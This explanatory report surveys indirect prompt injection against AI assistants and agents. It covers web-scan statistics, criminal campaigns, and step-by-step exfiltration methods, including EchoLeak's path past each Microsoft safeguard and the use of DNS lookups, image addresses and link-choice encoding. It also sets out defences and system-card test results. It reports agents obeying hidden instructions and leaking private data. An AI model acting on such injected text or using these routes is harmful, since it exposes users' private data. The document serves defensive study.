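An injection may work "without any input directly from the user", according to Google's account of protections for its office software. *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), a study of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, gives an example. An attacker sends a meeting invitation with an instruction written into the agenda. The victim's calendar adds the meeting automatically, and an assistant that summarises the calendar then processes the agenda, even though the victim has not accepted the invitation.

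She could add a warning to her question, asking the assistant to ignore any instructions in the documents. The warning would be more text in the same sequence as the email's instruction, and might or might not outweigh it. Reading the answer carefully would reveal the attack only if the attack had changed the answer.

### Where attackers and site owners put instructions

Instructions are usually hidden in parts of a file that software reads but people don't see. On a web page, these include text in the same colour as the background, type too small to notice, comments in the page's code, image descriptions, and metadata such as the summary a page supplies for link previews. Instructions can also be hidden in headers, the technical information that a server sends before each page and that browsers don't display.

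Emails and PDF files can also carry hidden text. Instructions in a comment in a shared software package can reach a programmer's coding assistant. Pictures can carry instructions to models that process images, and Greshake and colleagues had some success with this on a small open model. The first instruction can be short if it only sends the model to another page with longer instructions. The page's owner need not be involved. Proofpoint describes criminals' plans to put instructions into advertisements, which load on other people's websites.

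### Two scans of the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how common such instructions are. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections in the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After review, 12,075 real instructions remained on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

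Site operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions, more than half of them in headers. Another 17.6% were in material that others supply to a site, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users.

To study the instructions' aims, the team added 3,312 more from two services that scan internet servers, for a total of 15,387. An instruction could have more than one aim.

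| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbid the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make an automated visitor reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Override earlier instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

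Much of this looks like resistance to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The most common text, with 3,504 copies, tells a model to return random numbers. This doesn't affect human visitors, but it spoils the data for a machine that obeys it. The exact proportions are less certain because the team found the additional 3,312 by searching for injection phrases rather than by sampling the web.

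About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display. Another 4,608 were in ordinary parts of the page. When the team reloaded those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of these instructions and only 236 were visible. The rest were gone, or the page no longer loaded.

Google published its own scan, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It used the same archive but checked the matches differently.

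| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1.2 billion addresses from one month | Several monthly editions of 2–3 billion pages each |
| First step | Search for 3,963 phrases | Search for common phrases |
| Checking | Two reviewers, helped by software that grouped similar cases | Google's Gemini model, then human reviewers |
| Number confirmed | 12,075 | Not given |
| Main findings | Nonsense orders, bans on copying, tests for bots | Pranks, search promotion, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to keep AI agents out |
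| Data theft | 13 in the enlarged collection | A small number, unsophisticated |
| Change over time | 66% of the archived pages already had an injection a year earlier | Malicious cases up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 |

Some of the instructions Google found were benign, such as a request for AI systems to add useful context when they summarise the page. Others were hostile but crude. Several sites contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. An apparent attempt at data theft turned out to be a site owner's experiment.

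The 32% rise is hard to interpret without the counts. It could be an increase from 25 cases to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. The agreement between the scans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on Common Crawl and on known phrases, so they would miss the same kinds of cases.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 different instructions, each with its page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials.

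| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. The researchers attribute the effect of page structure to the code, which shows where an instruction was hidden. In their view, an instruction in a comment or an invisible element looks out of place, but the same words read like part of the article once software strips the code away.

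Failed replies explain only part of the difference. Many full pages were too long for the smaller models, which then gave no reply and so could not follow the hidden instructions. Counting only usable replies raises the last two rates to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still far below 3.9%. This correction is incomplete because failures were most common in the small models, which were also the most likely to follow the instructions.

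Headers appear only in the full server response. If any of the 100 instructions came from headers, the models never received them in the other three forms. The rates for those forms would then understate how often a model follows an instruction it receives.

The two commercial models pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of trials, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

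The test measures what is already on the web, which is mostly short, fixed text that nobody had adapted to a particular model. It also stopped at the summary, so it does not show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the instructions.

### What a keyword search misses

A search for known phrases finds only instructions that use them. David C warns against such filters because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues could also miss instructions in other languages, in code or in pictures. The scans are most likely to miss the better attacks, because a careful attacker also has reason to make an instruction read like a normal part of a business document, which is less likely to alarm a person who finds it.

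Sites can also show different pages to different visitors. An attacker could serve an injection only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, including the program that collects pages for the archive.

The largest gap is content outside the public web. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media, and it contains no private mailboxes, calendars or company folders. The figure of 8 pages per million is a minimum for openly worded instructions on the public web and can't be used to estimate how common they are in the employee's mailbox.

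### Low prevalence and chosen targets

The measured risk is small for an assistant that opens web pages at random. Over 1,000 pages, it has about a 0.8% chance of encountering one of these instructions and, at the plain-text rate of 3.9%, about a 0.03% chance of obeying one. People do not choose pages at random, which probably lowers the risk further, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites.

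An attacker who has picked a victim does not depend on chance encounters. He sends the employee an email, and her mailbox then contains an injection however rare they are elsewhere. It still has to reach the model's context, which Chang and colleagues showed an attacker can arrange in a search based on embeddings. After that, repetition helps. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

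1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each email has a 1% chance of success (s = 1%), sending one to each of 100 employees gives a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice, a filter that blocks one copy may block them all, while an attacker who learns from each failure could have a higher chance of success than the formula gives.

The harm from a hidden instruction also depends on what the model is being used for. A model that obeys an instruction to return random numbers ruins a summary. Khodayari and colleagues point out that customer-support agents may have access to user data and payment systems, so even a rare injection there could do serious harm.

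### Signs of criminal use

Reports of criminal activity in 2026 come mainly from security companies, which sell protection against it. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to get the page approved by an AI system that checks advertisements. Unit 42 called this the first reported attempt of its kind.

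Unit 42 writes that criminals are "actively" using indirect prompt injection as a weapon, but it knew of no confirmed case of an attack working on a deployed advertisement checker. It has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates them by what the attacker intends. A command to delete files therefore counts as critical even if no assistant would carry it out. The security company Forcepoint also reported cases on live websites in the week that Google published its scan, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

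By the summer, criminals were selling programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint found them advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. Some of the products looked doubtful; one, for example, put its instruction to send out spreadsheets in a part of the PDF that an assistant might never process. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use the technique regularly or on a large scale, and suggested that most have little need to change their methods because deceiving people still works well.

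Later reports describe attempts to obtain money. In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

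*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such emails. On 22 October, Sublime Security observed a campaign of false invoices for around $88,000, usually sent to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the recipient's company, added fake earlier messages to the thread, and offered an expiring 10% discount. An invisible part of the emails also contained an instruction for AI agents, written in special characters that a search for ordinary English phrases would have missed.

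The visible part of that email was a conventional fraud that could succeed without an AI system. Adding hidden text takes almost no extra effort, so a criminal has reason to include an injection even if very few assistants follow it.

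## How a followed instruction sends private data out

If the assistant follows the hidden instruction in the meal-allowance email, the employee's messages are exposed only if the assistant can read them and has a way to send them out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the system can access private data;
- it processes content that an attacker could have written;
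- it can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data.

This kind of theft requires a model that can access private data, reads untrusted content containing the attacker's instructions, and has a way to send the data out.

The employee's question about how much she may spend on meals is enough to meet all three conditions. The assistant searches her mailbox, which holds private data. The mailbox is also a source of untrusted content, because anyone who knows her address can email her. The assistant can also send email, so private data can leave that way. Removing the email tool would not necessarily stop data from leaving, because even an assistant that only displays text may show links and load images.

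### Routes out

The simplest way to send private data out is through a web address. An address can contain text after the site's name, and the receiving server can record the whole address in its log. The address of a search page, for example, often contains the search words. An injected instruction can tell an agent to add private text to an address on the attacker's server and then open it. The user sees only the finished answer. The software that runs the page-opening tool should block the request, because it can compare the address with those the user supplied.

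A company may have no record of the request that sends its data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and open a web address that included their text. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software could both miss it.

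The assistant can also put the address in its reply as a link, and the data leaves when the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the link contained data from the user's inbox in characters the user could not see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. The component that displays the reply should remove links to unapproved sites. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

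An image can send data out without a click, because the browser requests the image's address as soon as it displays the reply, and any data in the address goes with the request. The user may see a broken picture, or nothing unusual. The filter that checks replies can block the image, and so can the browser if the page has a content security policy, which lists the sites from which it may load images. In January 2026, according to Willison, an email with injected instructions made the assistant in the email program Superhuman send the contents of dozens of messages to a Google Form. Superhuman's policy allowed images from the Google domain that hosts the forms, and a form can store data that arrives in its address. Superhuman issued a fix.

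Sending a message is more direct. The assistant uses its email tool as designed, but with a recipient that the attacker chose. The employee might find the message later in her Sent folder, unless the assistant has deleted it. The sending tool should require her approval before it sends a message to anyone she has not named.

Data sent through a name lookup is harder to notice. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. That query can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive private text in the first part of a name, as in *offer-250000.example.com*. The data leaves during the lookup, even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site. The user sees nothing, so the software has to reject the name before looking it up.

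The agent can also upload a file, or create a link that lets anyone download it. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, which included Anthropic's own. According to Willison, the security company PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an injection could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The network filter checked the destination but not the account, and the user had little reason to suspect an upload to the company that made the agent.

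### Permitted steps, harmful sequence

Each step in such a theft can be one the system is meant to allow. The assistant is allowed to search the employee's mailbox because she is allowed to read it herself. It is allowed to read the outside email because that email is in her mailbox. It is also allowed to open web pages. If the software checks each action separately, it approves all three without checking whether text from the mailbox has ended up in the web address.

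A ban on private data in outgoing requests would block legitimate work too. Suppose the employee asks whether her hotel includes breakfast. The assistant finds her travel dates in a booking email and opens the hotel's website with those dates in the address. This also sends private data from her mailbox to an outside server, but it does so to answer her own question. To tell the two requests apart, the software needs a record of where the data came from, where it is going and whose instruction caused the request.

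*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a confused-deputy problem, in which an outsider misuses the agent's legitimate network access. Restricting an agent's access to files does not solve the problem if the agent's job includes opening web pages.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything in it. The attack had five steps:

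1. The attacker sent an employee an email from outside the company.
2. The email was long and had sections headed with subjects that staff often ask about, such as leave and the arrival of new employees. Each section repeated the instructions, so each gave the retriever another chance to select them.
3. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about one of those subjects, and Copilot retrieved part of the email for its context.
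4. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the address of an image.
5. The employee's browser displayed the reply and requested the image. A Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker's server, which recorded the address and the data in it.

Copilot could not send emails on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the data left through the displayed reply. Microsoft had safeguards at several points, but the attack got past all of them.

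| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming content | Detect instructions aimed at the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Filter on replies | Remove links and images that lead to outside sites | The filter recognised the usual notation for links but missed an alternative one |
| Browser's list of approved sites | Stop the page from loading images from other sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
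| References to sources | Show the user which documents the answer used | The email told its recipient never to refer to it |

In an early version of the attack, which defeated only the first two safeguards, the reply contained a link that the employee had to click. Turning the link into an image removed the need to click, but the browser blocked the request because the attacker's site was not on its list of allowed sites. The researchers then found a SharePoint service on the list that would forward the request, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams service did not require an invitation.

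According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the company. In the meal-allowance example, that would include any private correspondence the assistant had retrieved along with the travel policy.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI product, because earlier attacks needed the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile source or could extract only very limited data. Willison (2025) considers it an extended version of attacks already seen in about a dozen products. These views are compatible, since the data left by a familiar route, but the victim now only had to ask an everyday question.

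Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and both companies published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also began removing links in the alternative notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly gave companies an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

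EchoLeak was demonstrated on a working product, but Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and no theft by this method is publicly known. Outsiders can do little to check Microsoft's statement, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral worked from public documents and did not repeat the attack.

Copilot still had such leaks after the repair. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw in Copilot's company search that took one click to exploit. The link contained the hostile instruction, and the data went out in the address of an image. On 3 December 2026, Aim's former research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click routes. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak.

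### Four products in 2026

An attacker can get around a browser's list of approved domains by registering one that has expired. In 2025, the security company Noma Security did this with Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs AI agents on customer records. The researchers put instructions into a public web form that businesses use to collect sales enquiries, and Salesforce copied the enquiry into the customer records. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put private data into the address of an image on the researchers' domain. The browser sent them the data when it loaded the image, because the domain was still on the approved list. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to unapproved sites.

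In September 2026, another security company, Zenity, published an attack called SalesBleed that began with the same web form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack sent data out through name lookups, which got past Trusted URLs. Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes, but the same method could have reached any record the agent had permission to query.

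An attack on Atlassian's agent Rovo faced fewer obstacles. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise the team's task list. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add internal tasks and documents to a web address on the attacker's server and then open that address. Companies could switch off Rovo's web search, but Rovo could still open web pages. A user who reopened the chat would see only suggestions about the task list.

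Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across the user's Microsoft 365 account, asked for permission before sending messages to other people. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it did not ask before messaging the user. Although the user was already allowed to see the data, these messages could expose it to others because they could contain images from outside sites. An injected instruction made the agent put download links for the user's files into the images' addresses, and the links reached the attacker when the user opened the message. Anyone with a link could download the file without logging in.

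The instruction took up 5 lines of an 81-line "skill" file, a set of instructions users can add to the agent. The attack succeeded in all five trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could be from about 48% to 100%. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which searched for recent files more thoroughly than the default setting did and so exposed more of them.

The Claude chatbot had a stricter rule about web addresses. Its page-opening tool accepted an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already opened. Claude therefore could not add private text to an address and open it. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got around the rule with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. The site had instructions for Claude to spell out its user's name by opening one link at a time.

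Claude was permitted to open all the addresses, but the order in which it opened them revealed the user's data. Each choice among 26 links can convey one letter (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits), so a six-letter name takes six page visits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the trap harder for people to find.

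The four cases were demonstrations by researchers, and the published accounts describe no theft from real customers.

| Product | How the data left | Click needed to release it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | Name lookup | No | Zenity reported it in June; Salesforce completed a fix on 18 August |
| Atlassian Rovo | Address opened by the agent | No | PromptArmor reported it on 23 May and published it more than two months later, still unrepaired |
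| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Images in a message to the user | The user had to open the message | PromptArmor published it in May as a risk of the design, not as a specific bug |
| Claude | Choice among permitted links | No | Anthropic said it already knew of the flaw, paid no reward, and stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched |

Microsoft did fix a different flaw in Copilot Cowork. The agent runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block access to untrusted sites. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* showed that hostile code could use a file-copying service outside the sandbox to contact the attacker's server. The code could keep running after the user clicked stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August.

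Zenity and PromptArmor sell protection against such attacks, so they have reason to publicise them. Their reports are good evidence that these routes existed, but they don't show how often anyone used them. Companies that connect their own tools may create routes that no vendor has tested. Willison notes that vendors usually respond by closing the route by which data leaves, which they can't do when a customer combines tools from several suppliers.

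### Measuring leaks by what agents do

The probability that a hostile document leads to a leak is the product of three others:

P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved) × P(data gets out, given followed)

Tests that only examine the model's replies can miss the data being sent out. Lan and colleagues at eBay therefore recorded requests that reached a server standing in for the attacker's. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a tool for opening web addresses. Its context contained a secret, and in each run the user asked it to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret out. Chang and colleagues also measured actions, by counting leaked login keys.

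The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. The instruction was to send the secret either in one request or in four fragments. This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 30 times.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. In 95% of those runs, the reply to the user looked harmless. A test that examined only the replies would have found about 21 leaks and put the rate near 4%. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the server received no requests. This is a weak control, because an agent is unlikely to contact the attacker's server if nothing in its context mentions it.

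Sending the secret in fragments made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Requests reached the server in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction asked for one request, and in 185 of 240 when it asked for four. A run counted even if only one request arrived, so not all of the 185 runs sent the whole secret. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 96.7% of the single-request runs and 26.3% of the fragmented ones. The figures for the fragmented runs are inconsistent, because the reported rate for the first three requests together is 15.8%, and under the paper's own definition it cannot be lower than the rate for the first request alone.

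The setting favoured the attacker because the agent always opened the hostile page, the secret was already in the context, and in the main experiment nothing blocked outgoing requests. The first and last terms of the formula were therefore close to 1, so the 88.1% mostly measures how often this model followed the instruction. The researchers suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the study tested only this one. In the web-page tests by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed injected instructions more often than larger ones did.

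Models can differ widely in how often they follow such instructions. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a study by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg. Hidden text in a blog post told an agent to look up a secret in a company's files and send it out with the web search tool. The team made 1,068 attempts on each model, varying the wording and encoding of the instruction. Some models regularly complied, while some other providers' models resisted nearly every attempt. Larger models were not consistently safer.

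Lan and colleagues also tested ways to stop the leak in the single-request version of the attack, with 30 runs each. A rule in the developer's prompt against following instructions from web pages lowered the leak rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the web content as untrusted had no effect by itself. Combining it with the rule gave a rate of 56.7%, but 30 runs are too few to distinguish that from 66.7%. A list of approved sites lowered the rate to zero, although the model still tried to send the secret in every run.

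There were also no leaks with filters that checked outgoing addresses for secrets, but those results are hard to interpret. Such filters act only after the model has made a request, yet the model's attempts fell to 23.3% with a filter for suspicious words and to zero with one for random-looking text. The result for the list of approved sites is clearer, but it applies to an attacker whose server was not on the list. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the request went to an approved Microsoft service that forwarded it.

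## Training models and filtering content to resist injected instructions

A list of approved sites can block a leak after the model has followed a hidden instruction, while other defences aim to stop the model from following it. Developers can mark retrieved text as data, train the model to ignore commands in it, or run separate classifiers that check the text and the agent's actions. These defences target instructions, so they would do little against the forged notice, which contains only a wrong number.

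### Marking retrieved text as data

*Spotlighting*, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, changes retrieved text before it enters the context. The developer's instructions describe the change and tell the model not to obey anything in text that has it. The method has three versions:

- *delimiting* puts a marker before and after each document, ideally a random one that an attacker cannot guess and imitate;
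- *datamarking* puts a symbol between the words, so that the mark continues through a long document;
- *encoding* rewrites the document in a code that a capable model can read but that does not look like an ordinary instruction.

With datamarking, a line of the travel policy might read "Meals^up^to^$75^a^day".

Spotlighting requires no extra training, so a developer can add it to any model. Delimiting adds only a few tokens. The other two versions make the text longer and harder to read, and weaker models may make mistakes with encoded documents.

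The main weakness is that the rule about marked text is only text in the context, and the model may not follow it. In tests by Lan and colleagues, for example, marking web content as untrusted had no effect by itself.

Marking is also poorly suited to attacks that alter the user's task instead of replacing it. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay a hotel bill, and someone has changed the account number on the invoice. The assistant has to take the number from the document, so a rule to treat the document as data does not help. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests spotlighting and other defences against this kind of tampering. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports separate results for attacks that make an agent use the wrong tool and attacks that change the details of a legitimate tool call, because defences perform differently on the two.

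Strengthening the model's instructions was the most effective single defence in *INFUSE* (2026), but its effect on the models' usefulness varied. The study compared 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, combining 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios.

### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers proposed the *instruction hierarchy* in 2024, which ranks instructions by source, with the developer above the user and the user above text from tools and documents. The model learns the ranking from two kinds of training examples.

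In the first kind, a lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked ones, and the right reply follows it. A user might ask a travel assistant to answer in Spanish, for instance. In the second kind, the lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the right reply is the one the model would have given without it. If s is the developer's instructions, q the question, d a document and j an injected instruction, the aim is

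F(s, q, d + j) = F(s, q, d)

Training makes this outcome more likely but does not guarantee it. A model may also overgeneralize and ignore instructions it should follow, such as the steps of a recipe the user has asked it to use. The ranking also helps only if the model detects a conflict, and it may not detect one when an instruction looks like a normal step in the user's task.

### Training on obeyed and ignored injections

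StruQ and SecAlign are related training methods. StruQ separates the instruction from the data with reserved markers, and its software deletes any copies of those markers from the data. StruQ then trains the model on ordinary tasks, some of which have an extra instruction inserted into the document. The correct reply always follows the original instruction and ignores the inserted one.

SecAlign also shows the model the wrong reply. Each training example has an input x containing an injection, a good reply y₊ that does the user's task, and a bad reply y₋ that obeys the injection. The method compares the model in training, π, with a copy from before the training, π₀:

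g(y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

loss = log( 1 + e^(−β × (g(y₊) − g(y₋))) )

The value g measures how much more probable a reply has become, and β sets how strongly the difference between the two replies' g values affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of g are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22 (with β = 1). Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

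Only someone who can change the model's parameters can use either method, which rules out most customers of commercial models. The training examples cover only some of the ways to phrase an injection, so the model may still follow others. As with the instruction hierarchy, developers need to check that the model still follows legitimate instructions in documents. That check needs a capable model. In the *CounterSteer* tests, Llama 3.1 8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 tasks with no attack, which made it hard to measure how much a defence reduced performance.

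Google and OpenAI use automated attackers to produce training material. SecurityBrief US reports that Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, teaching it to carry out the user's original request. In one email test of models from 2025, the success rate of an adaptive attack fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a newer attacking model that looks for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before a wider release.

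### Classifiers for content and actions

A classifier can screen a document before the main model uses it. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) built several simple ones in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*. Their malicious examples were submissions to a 2023 prompt injection competition, and their harmless examples were sentences from Wikipedia passages. They removed duplicates, balanced the two groups, and used 80% of the texts for training and 20% for testing.

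Some of their classifiers received each text as a list of word weights. In its basic form, the weight is

weight = (times the word appears in the text) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. The classifier learns which combinations of weights are typical of the malicious group.

Common words in that group included "please", "ignore", "translate" and "instructions". Wikipedia sentences seldom ask the reader to do anything, so a classifier trained to tell the two apart might learn to detect requests in general. It could then flag the company's travel policy, which is full of requests, and miss an injection worded as a statement. The competition texts were also direct attacks typed by participants, not instructions hidden in documents. *INFUSE* found a similar mismatch in its tests, where safety classifiers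 designed for chat did poorly on instructions embedded in an agent's surroundings.

Filtering can leave users without some of their content. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may leave suspicious material out of a response or not respond at all. If someone asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not provide one. A stranger could therefore disrupt the assistant by sending an email that the filter correctly detects.

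Another kind of classifier checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic combines both kinds in a setting called auto mode. Its "probes" inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The second check can catch a harmful action even if the first missed the text that caused it. But it has to distinguish, for example, a request that sends the employee's travel dates to her hotel from one that sends them to a thief. It also cannot catch an injection that only changes the model's answer, because there is no dangerous tool call to block.

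### How well current models resist

Developers publish test results in *system cards*, reports released with a model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed figures. Several of the tests come from the security company Gray Swan. One uses 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, in 37 scenarios. Others use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models.

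| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks: coding, other tools, screen control | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| The same attacks | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
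| Screen control, Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Web browser, attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The browser test used the full auto mode as its safeguard, while the coding and screen-control tests used only the probes. In the competition test, most successful attacks involved screen control.

The zero in the last row is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% if the 1,100 attempts were independent. If the ten attempts in each scenario were really variations on one, there were only 110 separate trials, and the limit rises to about 2.7%.

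The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable answered directly. By passing requests to Opus 4.8, the cybersecurity safeguard thus exposed users to injection attacks. The comparison may overstate Fable's resistance, however, because Fable answered only the requests that the classifier had found harmless.

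The benefit of the probes also depended on the model. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5 (both with extended reasoning on). One possible reason is that attacks strong enough to work on Sonnet could often evade the probes too.

The same problem affects any combination of layers:

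P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Anthropic notes that its two layers act at different points, one on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both. Checking at different points should make shared errors less common, but it cannot rule them out.

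### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models rank very differently depending on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for indirect attacks, averaged over attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for an earlier set of Gray Swan's competition attacks.

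| Model | OpenAI's tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol did worst in OpenAI's tests and best in Gray Swan's. The number of attempts explains part of the difference in size between the two sets of results, since a single Gray Swan attack succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, but it does not obviously explain why the order reversed. The tests used different attacks and tasks, and a model may resist one set better than another.

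Results for a single model vary too. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases in July and 4.8% in September. The benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two tests, and the September test included answers from the fallback model. In the coding test, the older Shade attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in July and 2.68% in September, again with fallback answers included. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts.

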